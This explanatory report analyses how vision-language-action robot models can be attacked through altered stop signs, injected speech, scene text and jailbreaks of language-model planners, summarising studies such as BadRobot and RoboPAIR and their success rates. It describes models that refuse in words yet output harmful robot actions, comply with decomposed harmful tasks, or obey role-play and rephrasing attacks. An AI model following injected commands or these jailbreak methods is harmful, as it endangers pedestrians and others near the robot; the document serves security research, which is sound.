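# Altered images and injected speech as jailbreaks of vision-language-action models

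## How a robot's model turns images and speech into actions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that turns camera images and a worded instruction into a robot's movements. Older robots split this work between separate programs for perception, planning and control, while a VLA model does all of it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the combined design as becoming dominant in general-purpose robots. Because the robot's movements depend on both images and words, a person who can alter either has a way to influence what the robot does. An attacker may target a safety cue, which is anything in the scene that should restrict the robot's actions, such as a stop sign, a warning label or a person in the way. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safety training or safety rules should prevent.

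A delivery robot has been instructed to carry a meal to an address across the road, and its camera shows a stop sign. An attacker who wants it to cross without stopping can alter the sign so that the model treats it as permission to go, or leave the sign alone and add a spoken "go" that the robot treats as an order from its operator. The spoken order alone creates a cue conflict, in which the image and the words call for different actions. Doing both removes the conflict because the image and the words then agree.

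The stop-sign robot in this example corresponds to no particular product, but its parts exist, mostly in different machines. Jones (2026), in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets*, reported that the Coco 2 robot drives without a remote human driver and can use streets and bike lanes at up to 13 miles per hour. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) describes a learned policy that steers a food delivery robot along sidewalks. Wessling (2026), in *Serve Robotics to deploy its autonomous delivery robots with Grubhub*, reported that Serve has begun to offer robots that customers can talk with. Serve sells this feature as advertising, and the announcement doesn't suggest that talking to the robot steers it.

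### One control step

*FoveaVLA* (2026) gives a compact definition of what the model computes:

π_θ(A_t | o_t, ℓ)

o_t is the observation at time t (the camera images plus the robot's own state, such as its joint positions), ℓ is the language instruction, A_t is an action chunk (a short list of the next movements), and θ is the model's weights. The expression, which roboticists call the policy, gives the probability of each possible chunk given the observation and the instruction. With a stop sign in o_t, a well-trained policy should give a low probability to every chunk that carries the robot over the line. The attacker wants that probability to be high. Changing θ would mean tampering with the model itself, but o_t and ℓ come from outside the model, and the altered sign changes o_t while the spoken "go" changes ℓ.

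Most VLA models have three parts: an image encoder, a language backbone and an action decoder. One example is π0.7, a model with about 5 billion parameters that the company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes each part in detail.

The image encoder cuts a picture into patches and turns them into tokens, lists of numbers that the rest of the network can process. π0.7 takes up to four camera views, each with up to six earlier frames, shrinks them to 448 by 448 pixels and passes them through an encoder with 400 million parameters. Li, Yin and colleagues explain that developers usually start with an encoder already trained on huge collections of captioned images, then freeze it or adjust it only lightly. This saves data, but it also means that many robots share a few encoders. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Embodied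 AI* that a weakness in a shared encoder carries over to every system built on it.

The three-part design has exceptions. NEO-VLA, which *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) introduced in November, has no separate encoder. A light first layer feeds the pixels almost directly to the backbone, with one token for each 32-by-32-pixel region. A stop sign 30 pixels across would overlap at most four of these regions, so very little of the input may carry the cue that the robot's action depends on.

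The language backbone is a large language model adapted to accept image tokens as well as words. It receives the picture, the instruction and the robot's state together, and uses attention to relate each token to others. By this point the stop sign and the word "go" are both vectors in one network, and no component is designed to rank one above the other. Training determines how much each input affects the output, and the inputs do not have equal influence. Li, Yin and colleagues add that the backbone inherits the known weaknesses of language models, including their tendency to follow instructions from the wrong source.

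The action decoder turns the result into movement. Some decoders generate actions one token at a time, like words. Others compute the numbers for a movement in one pass. A third method, flow matching, starts from random numbers and adjusts them in a few steps towards a plausible movement. π0.7 uses flow matching. Its decoder has 860 million parameters and produces a chunk of 50 actions in five steps. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 actions before it switches to a new chunk, which is 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of motion at 50 actions per second. A Coco 2 at top speed would cover nearly three metres in half a second, though the comparison is loose because π0.7 controls robot arms, some of them on mobile bases, and not street vehicles.

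The cycle then repeats with new images but the same instruction. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that the policy processes the task text again, together with the current observation, at every query. An altered sign therefore affects the model while it is in view, plus a few seconds if the model keeps earlier frames, as π0.7 does, whereas a false "go" that reaches the instruction field affects every step until something replaces it.

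The way developers train these models explains what a "safety rule" amounts to inside one. Most VLA models learn by behaviour cloning, which means imitating recorded demonstrations. Li, Yin and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as

L(θ) = −E[ Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, ℓ) ]

where a_t is the action the demonstrator took and o_≤t is everything observed up to that moment. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to what the demonstrator did. No term in it refers to safety. If the demonstrators stopped at stop signs, the model learns to stop when the image resembles the images in which they stopped. That is a statistical regularity, and it holds only as far as the resemblance does.

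### Where a safety rule can sit

A VLA model that outputs motor commands without first writing a plan is an end-to-end policy. A vision-language planner writes a plan or picks a named action such as "cross the road", and other software carries it out. Many current robots use both. Google DeepMind's pair from July 2026 is typical. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLA model, Gemini Robotics 2, that produces motor control, and a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that tracks the scene, plans the steps and passes them on. The planner's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and only text as output. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers register VLA models or navigation software as tools for the planner to call.

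A planner gives the developer more places to add a rule. The developer can write "always stop at stop signs" into its standing instructions. Because the plan is text, a second program can also check it before the robot moves. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this a natural security checkpoint. The planner can also supervise the VLA model. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes only once the area is clear. This safeguard relies on the planner's own reading of the scene, which an attacker would try to corrupt. The model card forbids safety-critical uses, including transportation. That ban would arguably cover a delivery robot in traffic.

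Developers of an end-to-end policy have to train a safety rule into the model's weights or enforce it with a separate controller that can refuse or override motor commands. They can also add the rule to the instruction text, but there it is only one of the inputs that affect the action. The policy produces no plan to inspect. Liu and colleagues observe that the model's internal activity is one of the few things left to check before it acts, but this activity is hard to interpret. Safety training that works on a model's text also may not carry over to its actions.

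An attack on the planner can reach the VLA model as an ordinary instruction, so combining the two kinds of model does not simply add their protections together. In the previous generation, as Google DeepMind (2025) described it, the planner sent the VLA model a natural-language instruction for each step, which served as the ℓ in the policy. If a stranger's "go" causes the planner to wrongly issue an instruction to cross, that instruction has the same form as any other unless the developer has added a record of where it came from.

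### From microphone to text

A microphone usually records the speech, and speech-to-text software transcribes it into a written instruction for the model. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes this process for VLA robots in general. *RIPA* (2026) tested a version of it on a robot controlled by a language model, using OpenAI's Whisper for transcription.

Many VLA models, then, never receive the sound. Typed text is the norm, though *Late Breaking Results* (Nan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) overstates this in writing that VLA models "universally" require it. The paper's own bibliography lists a 2025 model that accepts speech. Relying on text affects security because a transcript keeps the words but drops the voice, the loudness and the direction the sound came from, which a person would use to tell the operator from a passer-by. The model therefore lacks provenance,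 meaning reliable information about who or what produced an input. The system could establish provenance before transcription, for instance by checking who is speaking, but the model cannot recover it from the words.

Speech-π0.5, which Nan and colleagues introduced in October 2026, compresses a spoken instruction into 32 tokens without transcribing it first. It feeds these tokens directly to the backbone of π0.5, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence. The robot's first action came 109 milliseconds after the speech input, compared with 324 milliseconds when Whisper transcribed the speech first, a step that took 217 milliseconds. On two sets of simulated tabletop tasks, the direct model succeeded in 89.2% and 86.0% of trials, compared with 95.6% and 95.0% for the route through text. The text figures may overstate the success of the transcription route, because the paper labels them "text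 oracle", which suggests that the policy received the correct words rather than Whisper's transcript.

Speech-π0.5 receives the sound of a command, but there is little reason to think it can tell who is speaking. It is trained to respond to speech as the original model responds to the same words in writing, and Nan and colleagues count it a success that unfamiliar accents barely change the result. A model trained this way learns to ignore differences between voices, which makes it easier to use but doesn't protect it against an impostor.

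### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often a small one, that an attacker computes to alter the model's output. Li, Zheng and colleagues separate digital perturbations, which change pixel values in the image file, from physical ones, which change something in the world, such as the surface of a road sign. Physical attacks are harder because they have to keep working as the robot moves and the distance, angle and light change. One of the survey's opening examples is that a small perturbation could make an autonomous vehicle misread a stop sign.

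In a prompt injection, the model understands text or speech from an untrusted source and treats it as an instruction. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker's words enter alongside the task description, from indirect injection, where the words are in the robot's surroundings, such as on a printed notice or label, and reach the model through the camera. An altered stop sign is a perturbation if computed markings distort how the model encodes it, but an injection if someone writes "go" on it and the model reads the word correctly. In the case of injection, the fault lies in letting text in the scene act as a command.

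Direct and indirect prompt injection are harder to tell apart when the input is sound. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that audio can serve as data and as instruction at the same time. If a robot obeys any voice within range, any bystander can inject instructions directly. The same paper treats jailbreaks as a form of direct injection, typically by the model's own user. That is too narrow for robots, because someone other than the user can make a robot cross the road by defacing a sign or calling out "go".

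Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can use them to calculate which change to the input will shift the output most. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or has no access to the model at all. Liu and colleagues also describe an intermediate, grey-box attacker, who may know the architecture or the robot's list of skills.

The attack success rate is the share of trials that meet the attacker's stated goal, so it means little without knowing that goal. For the stop-sign robot, one study might count a success when a planner writes "proceed", another when a policy outputs forward motion, and a third only when the wheels cross the line. Liu and colleagues argue that a physical attack succeeds only if the model accepts the order, the planner forms a matching plan and the robot can carry it out, and that counting every failure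 to refuse as a physical success "systematically overestimates" the risk. The test method can also inflate the rate. *When Prompts Control Robots* inserted its "printed" text directly into the model's list of observations, without using a camera, and so calls its own rates an upper bound.

### What the attacker may control

Setting aside people who tamper with the training data, an attacker of the stop-sign robot could stand in any of five positions.

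| Position | What the attacker does | What changes for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Alters the sign, or places another sign or label in view | The camera works properly and records a doctored scene |
| The sound in the room or street | Speaks, or plays a recording, near the microphone | The transcript contains words the operator never spoke |
| The sensor | Aims light, ultrasound or electromagnetic interference at the camera or microphone | The recording no longer matches the scene or the audible sound |
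| The transcription service | Changes the text that the service returns | The instruction is false although the recording is genuine |
| The robot's internal messages | Sends or edits messages between the robot's programs | Any message may be false, including a plan or a motor command |

Attacks from the first two positions need the least equipment. Sensor attacks need special hardware, but the attacker can switch them on and off and leave no mark on the sign. Lu and colleagues simulated eight sensor attacks on four VLA models, six against cameras and two against microphones, and also tried attacks on a real robot arm. The transcription service is a separate target when it runs on someone else's computers. An attacker with full control of the internal messages can forge motor commands, and so hardly needs to deceive the model. Improving how the model handles conflicting cues would not stop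 such an attacker.

Researchers have not studied these positions equally. Of the 58 attacks recorded in the survey by Liu and colleagues, 29 involve perception and sensors, a category that includes computed markings on real objects, and few involve networks and internal messages. Liu and colleagues caution that such counts measure what researchers chose to study, not how likely an attack is in the field.

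An attacker's position and knowledge of the model are also independent. Lu and colleagues assume an attacker who has lasers and ultrasonic speakers but knows nothing about the model inside the robot. An attacker with only a printer could know more. OpenVLA, one of the models they tested, has public weights, so anyone can download it and develop a white-box attack before going near the robot.

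## Which input wins when the camera and the instruction disagree

Whether an attacker gains more by altering the stop sign or by injecting a spoken "go" depends on how strongly each input affects the robot's action. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, separate the two influences with Bayes' rule:

p(a | o, ℓ) ∝ p(a | o) · p(ℓ | a, o)

Here o is the observation, ℓ is the instruction and a is an action. The first factor on the right is the probability of the action given the scene alone. The second is the probability of the instruction given the scene and the action, so it measures how well the action fits the instruction. The sign ∝ means the products still need rescaling so that the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1.

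Bayes' rule holds for any consistent set of probabilities, so the formula describes how a policy behaves even if no component of the VLA model computes the two factors and multiplies them. Fang and colleagues offer the formula only as a "conceptual view".

Suppose the stop-sign robot has two options, "go" and "stop", and the scene with an intact sign gives "go" a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. An instruction that fits "go" four times as well as it fits "stop" multiplies those odds by 4, to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 0.31. An instruction that fits "go" 20 times as well produces odds of 20 to 9, or a probability of 0.69. If an altered sign has already moved the scene's probability of "go" to 0.5, the odds start at 1 to 1, and the weaker instruction raises the probability to 0.8.

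These numbers are invented, but they show why an attacker might combine an altered sign with an instruction. The altered sign alone gives "go" a probability of 0.5 and the 4 to 1 instruction alone gives it 0.31, so only the two together make "go" the more likely action. The example assumes that altering the sign doesn't change the 4 to 1 ratio. In a real policy it might, because the second factor also depends on the observation.

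### Why a policy can learn to ignore its instruction

If a policy ignores language, every instruction has a ratio of 1 to 1 and the scene alone determines the action. Fang and colleagues call this a vision shortcut. It can arise because demonstrators collecting robot data tend to repeat one task many times in one scene. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cabinet. When one is in the picture, the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet".

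Information theory makes the point exact. The conditional entropy H(ℓ | o) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. The conditional mutual information I(ℓ; a | o) is what the instruction and the action reveal about each other beyond what the image already shows. The two are related by

I(ℓ; a | o) = H(ℓ | o) − H(ℓ | a, o) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

The inequality holds because the entropy of an instruction cannot be negative. If the image nearly determines the instruction, H(ℓ | o) is close to zero, so the mutual information must be too.

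Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, work out what this means for training. The same mutual information also equals H(a | o) − H(a | o, ℓ), which is how much the instruction improves the prediction of the action. These two entropies are the lowest average losses that a vision-only policy and a full policy can reach. So if H(ℓ | o) is at most some small number ε, then

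L_full ≤ L_vision ≤ L_full + ε

A policy that ignores its instructions loses at most ε, and training puts little pressure on it to do anything else.

Xu and colleagues estimated H(ℓ | o) by training a classifier to guess the instruction from one randomly chosen video frame. The estimate was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ on data from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and 0.072 on the team's own more varied data, which had 75 instructions. Even the second figure is far below the value of about 4.3 that would result if the frames revealed nothing and all 75 instructions were equally common, assuming natural logarithms.

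A delivery robot's data would probably look different, since almost any street can appear with almost any address, and H(ℓ | o) could be large. But if the demonstrators stopped at every stop sign whatever the address, the mutual information between the instruction and the decision to stop at the line is again zero, and the data don't determine how the robot will react to a "go" that contradicts the sign.

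### Success without instructions

Lian and colleagues tested how well a policy performs using only images. They trained one model, built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, with and without instructions. On 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the vision-only version succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the version with language in 47.8%. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO. Fang and colleagues took three policies already trained with language and removed the instruction at test time. The table gives success rates in percent on LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

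| Policy and input | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues' model, trained with instructions | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| The same model, trained without them | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025), with instruction | 97.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 (2025), with instruction | 98.8 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
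| π0.5, instruction removed | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| π0 (2024), with instruction | 96.8 | 98.8 | 85.2 | 95.8 |
| π0, instruction removed | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

The Goal column differs from the others because all ten Goal tasks share one scene, so the image does not show which task the operator wants. In the other groups, the scene is mostly enough to identify the task.

Lian and colleagues' comparison shows that a policy can solve most of these tasks without language, but not, as they conclude, that a policy trained with language ignores it. Removing the instruction from a trained policy comes closer to testing that, but an empty instruction is itself an unusual input. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 react strongly to empty instructions but comparatively little to rephrased ones. π0 may therefore have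 collapsed because it needs some familiar sentence, not because it understands the sentence. To find out which input decides what the policy does, researchers have to make the camera image and the instruction disagree.

### Instructions that contradict the scene

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether policies follow the camera or the instruction when the two disagree, using 21,350 LIBERO episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with π0.5. They started each conflict episode from the opening position of one task, gave the policy the instruction for a different task that was possible in the same scene, and recorded which task it completed.

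On Goal, where only the words identify the task, both policies carried out the swapped instruction in 97% of episodes. On Object, where each task has its own arrangement of surrounding objects, OpenVLA-OFT carried it out in 0 to 1% of episodes and did the scene's usual task in 97 to 100%. A single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four groups followed the swapped instruction in 98% of episodes on Goal and 0% on Object, so the same weights can follow language almost always in one scene and never in another. On Object, π0.5 completed the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%.

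Xie and Alanwar also degraded each input. When they replaced the instruction with gibberish on Goal, the policies performed a default task instead of stopping. For OpenVLA-OFT, this was turning on the stove or putting a bowl on it. Blurring the camera images cut OpenVLA-OFT's completion of the instructed task from 97% to 11%. A poor image mostly made the policy fail, rather than complete the wrong task as it did when given a clear but wrong instruction.

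One of Xie and Alanwar's experiments limits what the information bound can explain. They painted a coloured square in the corner of every Goal training image, using a different colour for each task, so the image alone identified the task. By the argument above, the policy could have stopped using language. It still followed 92% of conflicting instructions, compared with 93% for a control policy trained without squares. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the pretrained model already being able to fit the data from the words, so that it never learned to use the square. When either input is enough to identify the task, the policy seems to use whichever was easier to learn from first. Their evidence comes from one simulated benchmark, and they note that the link between redundancy and instruction-following is based on only three groups of tasks.

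Fang and colleagues built a harder test, LIBERO-CF, with 50 tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes. Each task has a feasible instruction that the policy had rarely or never seen in that scene during fine-tuning. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7% of trials and completed the requested task in 0.4%, but it completed the scene's old training task in 78.6%. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% and completed the requested task in 13.2%, but still completed the old one in 60.9%. Removing the old task's object from one group of scenes doubled average success on the new instructions from 20% to 40%, which is good evidence that seeing the familiar object partly caused the failures.

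In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the same effect outside simulation when they changed the instruction to name a different visible object in six real scenes. π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and the requested one in 10.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%. Simple classifiers could still identify the requested object from the policies' internal activity with high accuracy, so the policies had encoded the new instruction even though they rarely followed it.

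Results vary considerably even for models with the same name. On conflicting instructions in LIBERO's Object scenes, Fang and colleagues found that π0.5 completed the requested task in 5.8% of trials, while Jiang and colleagues found 11.5% and Xie and Alanwar found 28%. Differences in the tasks and in the fine-tuned copy of the model may explain the spread, so it would be unwise to quote any one of these figures as π0.5's obedience rate.

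Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, ran the reverse experiment, which is closer to altering a stop sign. They kept an instruction such as "move upward" fixed and swapped the image for one recorded during the opposite motion. With the matching image, a small policy they had trained for this test moved in the instructed direction in 98 of 100 cases. With the conflicting image it did so in 35%, compared with 50% by chance, so the wrong image reversed the motion more often than not. However, the test replaced the whole image with another genuine camera image, while a few marks on a sign change far less of the picture.

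In two broader comparisons, the scene usually mattered more than the instruction. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) concludes from six architectures that the scene determines the movement and that language matters only when the scene is ambiguous. In *DeRail* (2026), five policies failed almost completely when the researchers interfered with the images, while several still succeeded at a substantial rate without the original instruction.

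Even so, the inputs have no fixed ranking. In *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) blanked out either the images or the robot's sense of its own position and measured how far the predicted action moved. For one model, X-VLA, images accounted for 29.6% of the combined effect on LIBERO and about 93% on simulated tasks with a Google robot. They did not measure language in this way, but the result is a reason not to assume that a finding from one environment holds in another, especially when the change is from a tabletop to a street.

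### Do instructions retrieve memorised movements?

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. They think the instruction does determine which movement the robot makes, but only from a stock of familiar ones, and that vision then adjusts how the robot carries it out. On this view, a policy uses both inputs but fails to combine them.

In 381 targeted tests of π0.5 on changed LIBERO tasks, the robot followed a familiar behaviour 69% of the time, usually the task originally paired with the scene but sometimes another task from training. It followed the changed request, at least approximately, in 27% of the tests and moved incoherently in the other 4%. GR00T N1.7 showed familiar behaviour in 73% of its tests and correct behaviour in 14%. The scene alone can't easily explain the switches to another trained task, because those tests kept a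 familiar scene and changed only the instruction.

The researchers also tested choosing a target separately from tracking it. When they moved the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it. When they swapped two objects and shifted them, in all nine trials the arm tracked whichever object now stood in the familiar place. So the arm was following the wrong object rather than replaying fixed coordinates.

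Chen and colleagues also replaced the internal state that π0.5 passes to its action decoder with the state from another task. The arm finished nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 controls. This shows that the state influences where the arm goes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the words, because the substituted state also carried information from the other task's image.

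In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) largely reconcile the two accounts. They left a scene unchanged, requested a different object in it, and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to where the scene's original task had always happened, which is the vision shortcut again. π0, π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to where the requested object had been during training, even though it was now somewhere else. Zhang, Li and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut. It may also explain some of the 42% of episodes in which Xie and Alanwar's π0.5 completed neither task, since an arm that reaches for an object's old position can easily fail to grasp anything useful.

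They then traced how the instruction reaches the action in π0.5. One route runs through the image, where the words help to locate the named object, and the other runs directly from the words to the action. After they moved the target, the unmodified policy reached it in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the image route reduced that to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The policy could therefore find the object, but the direct effect of the instruction often overrode what it had found. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route left 199 of 200 reaches intact. The remembered and actual positions were the same there, so ordinary tests would not have exposed the problem.

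### Training remedies

Most proposed remedies are meant to make the instruction matter more, and the simplest change the training data. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting scenes in which several tasks are possible, so that only the instruction determines which one to do. Chen and colleagues vary the scene instead, pairing one instruction with different scenes that need different movements. On a real robot arm, with 400 demonstrations in each case, this raised success at unseen positions from 3 to 30 of 40 trials. Success rose to 35 when they also trained on the matching demonstrations together.

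LangForce trains one branch of the model to predict actions from images alone and another to predict them from images and words. It adds a term to the training objective, log p(ℓ | a, o) − log p(ℓ | o), that rewards actions for carrying information about the instruction that the image does not supply. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, and on a real vegetable-sorting test from 59.2% to 80.8%. Xu and colleagues train the vision-to-action part first, freeze it, and then train the part that responds to language. When the requested task changed, their policy succeeded in only 10% of trials, compared with 1% for π0.5. Lin and colleagues go furthest and pretrain on 33,000 short movements with instructions but no images, so the model cannot learn a vision shortcut at that stage.

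Other methods leave the trained weights alone. Fang and colleagues compute one action with the instruction and one without, then push the result further in the direction in which the instruction moved it:

a_new = a_vision + ω (a_full − a_vision)

Amplifying the whole instruction, with ω set to 1.5 and a separately trained vision-only branch, raised π0.5's rate of contact with the requested object from 30.8% to 46.3% and its success rate from 13.2% to 21.7%. Zhang, Li and colleagues instead strengthen the instruction's route through the image and suppress its direct route. This raised π0.5's success rate on moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%. Their method is more selective, because amplifying the whole instruction also amplifies the part that sends the arm to the wrong place.

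### What follows for attacks on images and on speech

None of these experiments involved a traffic sign or a hostile speaker, so the following conclusions about the stop-sign robot are inferences. If its policy takes a vision shortcut, the altered sign is the greater danger. Lin and colleagues' reversed motions show how strongly a misleading image can affect such a policy, whereas a spoken "go" would have little effect on which action it selects. If the scene allows several familiar actions, the injected command is the stronger attack, because both of Xie and Alanwar's policies carried out 97% of swapped instructions in that situation.

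An instruction shortcut is arguably worse for safety than either, since a familiar command could trigger a learned movement where it is no longer appropriate. A robot that had learned to cross at a certain kind of junction might start to cross on hearing the usual words, even if someone had since put up a stop sign. An attacker could also alter the image, because vision still guides the movement once it has begun. All of this concerns end-to-end policies. Vision-language planners can fail in the opposite direction, by relying on text and ignoring a sign in plain view.

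Ignoring language gives a policy only weak protection from injected speech, partly because the protection depends on the scene. The OpenVLA-OFT policy that followed 0% of conflicting instructions on Object followed 98% on Goal, and an attacker can wait for a scene where the policy follows instructions. Words that can't change the robot's target can also still disrupt its movements, which is dangerous if the robot fails halfway across a road, for example. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence in LIBERO's Object scenes, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% and GR00T N1.7's from 98.5% to 52.8%.

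A policy that doesn't use language will ignore its operator's "stop" as well as a stranger's "go". In the worked example, the altered sign leaves the probability of "go" at 0.5. An operator's instruction that favours "stop" 20 to 1 would lower that to about 0.05 in a policy that uses language, but it would stay at 0.5 in one that doesn't.

The remedies that restore the operator's influence give an attacker the same influence. If Fang and colleagues' method acted on the odds in the example, setting ω to 1.5 would raise the instruction's odds in favor of "go" from 4:1 to 8:1 and the overall probability of "go" from 0.31 to 0.47, with the sign intact. The method actually adjusts the movement itself, so these figures are only illustrative. But its formula doesn't depend on who gave the instruction, so a false command that reaches the instruction field gets the same boost as a real one.

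## Why safety training on text does not carry over to images and actions

A robot that follows instructions closely needs a way to refuse harmful ones. Developers train chatbots to do this, and many robot planners run on models that went through the same training. But the training consists mostly of written requests and answers, while a robot also takes in images and responds with movement.

### What a jailbreak means for a robot

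A chatbot jailbreak gets the model to write something it should have refused. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes how the meaning of a jailbreak changes from prohibited text to harmful action once a language model controls a machine.

Three failures can lead to a dangerous action. In harmful compliance, a planner has the information it needs to recognise the danger but agrees to the request anyway. In a word-action mismatch, the model refuses the request in its written reply but still outputs robot commands that carry it out. In a misperception, the model misreads the scene and takes an action that would be right if its reading were correct.

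The altered stop sign makes the planner misperceive the scene. If the planner reads the sign as permission to go, it can cross the road and still follow the rule "always stop at stop signs". The false spoken command can cause failures even when the sign is intact and the planner recognises it. Crossing because a stranger said "go" is harmful compliance, and writing "I must wait" while selecting "cross the road" is a mismatch between text and action. When the attacker uses both methods, the altered sign removes the planner's reason to refuse the command. An investigator could partly separate these cases by asking the planner what sign it saw, but most end-to-end policies cannot answer.

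Published definitions conflict on whether the altered sign counts as a jailbreak. *BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) counts a system as jailbroken if a malicious input, which can include visual data, makes its words or actions unsafe. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists "cross-modal injection", in which something other than text hijacks the planner's intent, as a variant of jailbreaking. But its map of attacks separates jailbreaking, which corrupts the robot's intent, from adversarial images and from changes to the robot's surroundings.

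The broad definition describes the outcome well, since the robot does what its safety rules should have prevented, but it is a poor guide to fixing the problem. The word "jailbreak" will probably make developers think of more refusal training, but a robot that interprets the sign as permission will not detect anything it should refuse.

### The 2024 attacks on robot planners

*BadRobot* (July 2024) documented the mismatch between what a model says and the actions it outputs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues built a planner that returned a written response and a list of robot actions as separate fields of one output. When asked to attack someone with a knife, GPT-3.5-turbo apologised and declined in the response field but listed the movement for the attack in the action field. The researchers suggest that safety training contains far more ordinary language than code, and that "safe" is harder to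 define for code.

One study tested 277 harmful requests, both plainly worded and under three attacks that require only talking to the robot. The first attack gave the model a villainous role to play. The second exploited the mismatch between the model's safety in text and in actions by pressing for complete, structured output. The third rephrased the request as innocent-sounding steps with the same result. GPT-4-turbo produced the harmful action for 25% of plain requests, and for 83%, 66% and 65% under the three attacks, respectively. GPT-4o did so for 24% of plain requests, and for 45%, 54% and 49% under attack.

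These rates count all harmful actions, whatever words came with them, so the 66% doesn't measure how often words and actions disagreed. A defence that checks whether the two fields match gives some indirect evidence of such disagreement. On LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, it cut the success rate of the mismatch attack from 36% to 21% and had much less effect on the other two attacks. With GPT-4-turbo, speech-to-text and real robot arms, the average success rate was 68.57%, compared with 22.85% for plain requests.

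*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, October 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, which automates the search for prompts that make a robot's model comply with harmful requests. It extends a chatbot attack called PAIR. One language model writes a prompt, the robot's model answers, and a judge model scores the answer from 1 to 10 for harmfulness. The attacking model then uses the score to revise the prompt. RoboPAIR adds a second scorer that checks whether the robot could run the resulting commands. The search stops after at most ten rounds.

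The researchers tested three systems with seven harmful tasks each, five times per task. The table gives successes out of 35.

| System | Plain request | Repeated with fewer details | Fixed template | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, Nvidia's driving model | 5 | 35 | 33 | 9 | 35 |
| Jackal wheeled robot with GPT-4o | 1 | 32 | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Unitree Go2 robot dog with GPT-3.5 | 3 | 34 | 31 | 17 | 35 |

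An attack on Dolphins counted as successful if the model wrote a dangerous driving plan, while an attack on the Go2, which took voice prompts through a phone app, counted only if the robot carried out the action. All of these models are now old.

All five of Dolphins' failures on plain requests came from one task, in which the researchers showed it a video with a stop sign and asked it to accelerate through. It agreed every time without a jailbreak, even though the sign was genuine and the instruction was openly bad. It refused every plain request to run a red light or drive into pedestrians. Five trials on a single clip can't establish much about stop signs in general, but they show that a model can refuse some traffic violations and accept a similar one.

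In a test from the "fewer details" column, a robot that had refused to deliver a bomb obeyed when Robey and colleagues asked it only to walk forward and sit down. Those instructions would be harmless without the bomb. The researchers conclude that the harm of a robot's action depends on its context, and that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned" even without an adversary. Similarly, "go" is an ordinary order on a clear pavement but a dangerous one at a stop sign.

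Attacks borrowed from chatbots had mixed results on robots. To succeed, an attack has to leave the planner able to carry out the harmful action. In *BadRobot*, existing jailbreak prompts lowered GPT-4-turbo's rate of harmful action from 25% to between 1% and 14%, because the model took on the prompt's persona and stopped behaving as a robot controller. The fixed template that Robey and colleagues used worked in most trials on all three of their systems. PAIR did much worse than the template, because its prompts often asked for information instead of action, or led to commands that the robot didn't support.

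### The same model refuses less when it acts

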